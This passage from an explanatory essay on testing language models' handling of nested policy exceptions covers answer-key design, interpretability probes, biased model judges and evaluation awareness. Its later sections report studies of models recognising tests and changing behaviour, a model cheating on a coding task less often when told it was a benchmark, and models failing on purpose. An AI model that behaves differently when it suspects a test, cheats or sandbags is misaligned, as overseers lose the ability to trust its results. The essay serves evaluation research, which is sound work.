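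| The same, but a clinic will correct the mistake today | 4 | keep | keep | keep |
| The same, but the clinic has cancelled the appointment | 5 | disclose | keep | disclose |
| The infection is dangerous, the partner knows it is not cured, and the clinic has cancelled the partner's appointment | 2 | keep | keep | disclose |

A model that relied on the last fact alone would pass at every depth in the first four rows. It would fail in the fifth, where the cancelled appointment doesn't matter because the partner isn't mistaken about anything. Without such cases, the tester could mistake a shallow habit for mastery of the policy at depth 5.

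The tester has to settle the right verdicts before seeing any model's answers, because a model's fluent argument could persuade the tester to change the answer key. Verdicts from people on whole depth-5 cases would be unreliable, since people have more chances to disagree as depth grows. Reviewers such as doctors and patients' representatives could instead judge each exception separately. For example, they could judge whether the partner's knowledge still justifies silence if the partner believes the infection is cured. The tester would drop any exception the reviewers dispute, and a short program would combine the rest into a verdict for every case. The reviewers would then read a sample of complete cases. If a computed verdict looks wrong to them, one of the exceptions probably needs rewording.

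This replaces one difficult judgment about a deep case with several easier ones about shallow cases. It shows only that people accept each part of the policy, not that the policy is morally right. A model might understand the policy and disagree with it, so the tester should ask separately what the policy requires and what the model would do.

Nobody can fully control the second step for a language model, because its pretraining data included text about medical confidentiality. Using a policy about an invented institution would prevent the model from relying on remembered verdicts, but it could still apply a general skill at handling nested exceptions that it learned from legal texts.

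### Forecasting behaviour from attention patterns

A tester can only test for heuristics that someone has thought of, so it would help if researchers could look inside a network and predict how it will behave on kinds of cases they have not tried. Li and colleagues attempted this with their 270 bracket networks, whose behaviour had clustered around counting, nesting and a check on the first symbol.

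The researchers examined how each attention head distributes its attention when the network reaches the end of a string. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "()))", the last two positions are violations. They called a head hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, it gave every violation more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less. A network can classify its training strings without such a head, by counting alone, but a network that has one is tracking the information that NESTED requires and EQUAL-COUNT ignores.

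Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings, as NESTED would. Li and colleagues identified the heads using only strings like those in training. This method missed about a third of the networks that rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings, so the absence of a hierarchical head is much weaker evidence of how a network will behave than its presence.

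They also compared this forecast with a simpler one based on the number of layers and the weight decay. They scored both forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen network that follows NESTED above a randomly chosen one that does not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Forecast based on | Familiar settings | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
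| Layers and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone gave the better forecast when the researchers had already tested other networks with the same settings. Without those earlier tests, the settings were nearly useless, but the heads still helped. A developer with a new kind of model has no such tests to rely on.

An attention head can predict which rule a network follows without causing the network to follow it. Li and colleagues forced all the heads in each network to spread their attention evenly. In networks with heads that always attended more to violations, this weakened the NESTED behaviour, as expected. In networks with heads that did so only when the string's last position was itself a violation, the NESTED behaviour became stronger, which suggests that these heads may have been counteracting the behaviour they predicted.

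This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the patterns tended to weaken NESTED for both types, and a quarter of the second type behaved like the first on the out-of-distribution strings. Disabling the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a developer who checked only those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

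The method worked on small networks, with two known rules and many trained copies to compare. It predicted which of the two rules a network would follow, but a network following either rule could have a depth cap. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

### What simplified models and probes miss

Researchers also try to understand a network by replacing part of it with something simpler. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the simplified version fails on the same inputs as the original. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks matched distant brackets perfectly on familiar strings and about 75% of the time on more deeply nested ones. The networks learned a method similar to Yao and colleagues'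 two-layer method, which locates brackets by their depth.

The researchers then simplified the second layer in two ways:

- They compressed the vectors that attention compares. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar strings. On deeper strings, even a version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.
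- They made each position attend only to its highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. This version closely matched the original on every test except the one with deeper strings, where it did slightly better.

The compressed version understated the network's depth limit, and the other version overstated the network's accuracy on deep strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the compressed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that matter in unfamiliar cases.

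The problem doesn't always arise. They also trained small models on Java code with brackets nested up to three deep. Compressed versions matched these models about as well on more deeply nested Java as on Java nested up to three deep, though less well on other programming languages. Human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next, so an exact record of depth may matter less.

A probe is a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to read off some quantity, such as the current nesting depth of brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies whether networks use the quantities that probes can read. On familiar strings, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. When the probe was fitted to strings of depth 4 or less and tested on strings of depth 8 or more,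 the correlation fell to 0.38, and the readings were less accurate than a constant guess. The network, which had trained on strings up to depth 10, still matched over 99% of distant brackets correctly. A probe can therefore fail at greater depth even when the network does not.

Removing the depth signal from the network's activity had almost no effect on its answers. But when Sharma and colleagues took the vectors that determine attention and removed the directions their probes had found, attention to the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one. The network probably uses depth to find the partner and no longer needs it afterwards.

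The same caution applies to moral cases. A probe might read "the partner is in danger" from a language model's activity even if the model's verdict doesn't depend on that information, or depends on it at an earlier stage than the one the researchers changed. Internal evidence is most useful for suggesting which cases to test next.

### When nobody knows the training depth

Outsiders can't set a commercial model's training depth or look it up, and its developer probably hasn't measured it either.

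A tester can find the depth at which a model stops being reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on chains of nested functions and measured the greatest depth at which a single call succeeded at least 80% of the time. It was 3 for one model, 2 for three models and 1 for the other seven. A user can learn from this where to be careful, but not whether the model has gone beyond its training data. An 80% success rate may also be too low for practical use. When the researchers split chains of eight functions into pieces of the measured depth, the four models with a depth above 1 solved 24% to 51% of the chains, fewer than they solved at one level per call.

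Another option is to test the model on cases deeper than any it is likely to have read, well past the depth of 5 found in American statutes. If a model applied an invented policy correctly at depth 15, it probably would not be relying on memory of similar cases. A failure at depth 6 would be harder to interpret, because the model might have seen many examples of that depth or almost none.

Researchers can also control the later stages of training in open models. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues filtered the general chat data before training individual values into their models. They used a language model to remove every example relevant to those values, which left 19,748 examples. A similar filter could remove examples above a chosen moral depth, if it could measure depth accurately. Pretraining would still be a source of uncertainty, but testing the model before and after the controlled training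 would show how much that training added.

### Judges with the same blind spot

Researchers often use one language model to score another's answers, as the study by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did to measure how well each answer fitted a value. If the judge has the same depth limit as the model it scores, the scores can favour wrong answers over right ones. Suppose both use only the first two exceptions in the hospital's policy. At depth 3, the model wrongly keeps the secret and the judge marks this as correct. If another model followed the whole policy, the judge would mark its answer as wrong. If a developer used these scores as rewards, training would teach the limit to models that did not have it.

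Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked six models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. All the transcripts in this experiment came from real use. All six judges rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, whichever company had made the judge. The paper traces most of the effect to writing style. The judges were rating realism, not morality, but the result shows that models from competing companies can share a superficial bias.

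The simplest remedy is to have the model answer "keep" or "disclose" and a program compare the answer with the key, so that no judge is needed. If the test requires a free-form reply or an action, a judge need only report whether the model disclosed the secret, which involves no nested exceptions, and the program can compare that report with the key. When a judge has to assess the model's reasoning, the tester should first try the judge on cases with known verdicts at every depth, and stop using it at the depth where it begins to fail.

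### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models by showing them transcripts and asking about where each came from. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts inside all six models it studied. Neither result shows that models behave differently because of this.

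Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

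Some newer models may be more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment using a programming task that tempts models to cheat. When an added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured.

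In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for depth tests, because deeper cases may look more artificial. Few real patients have a partner who knows about an infection, thinks it is cured and has just had an appointment cancelled. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its performance could hold up at greater depth for that reason alone. A model that treats artificial cases as puzzles with no consequences could instead perform worse, and the drop could look like a depth limit.

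A tester can check for this by asking the model, in separate runs, whether each case looks like a test. Comparisons between depths should then use cases that the model rates as equally realistic. Varying what the model is told about the test's purpose, at every depth, could also help by showing how much the results change.

More realistic cases would help too. One approach starts from a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that this still leaves clues that the conversation is a test. Even after the model under test had rewritten the last nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the original conversation affected how realistic the transcript seemed. With access to a model's internal activity, researchers can try to suppress its recognition of a test directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting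 Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which this made a specially trained model behave in a test as it did with real users.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good results become more doubtful than its bad ones. A right verdict at depth 5 shows that it can apply the policy at that depth, but it might not do so when it controls a real patient's records. If it is trying to do well and still gets depth 3 wrong, it probably can't apply the policy reliably at that depth. The main exception is a model that fails on purpose. Factual questions about the same cases may not expose this, because it could deliberately fail those too.
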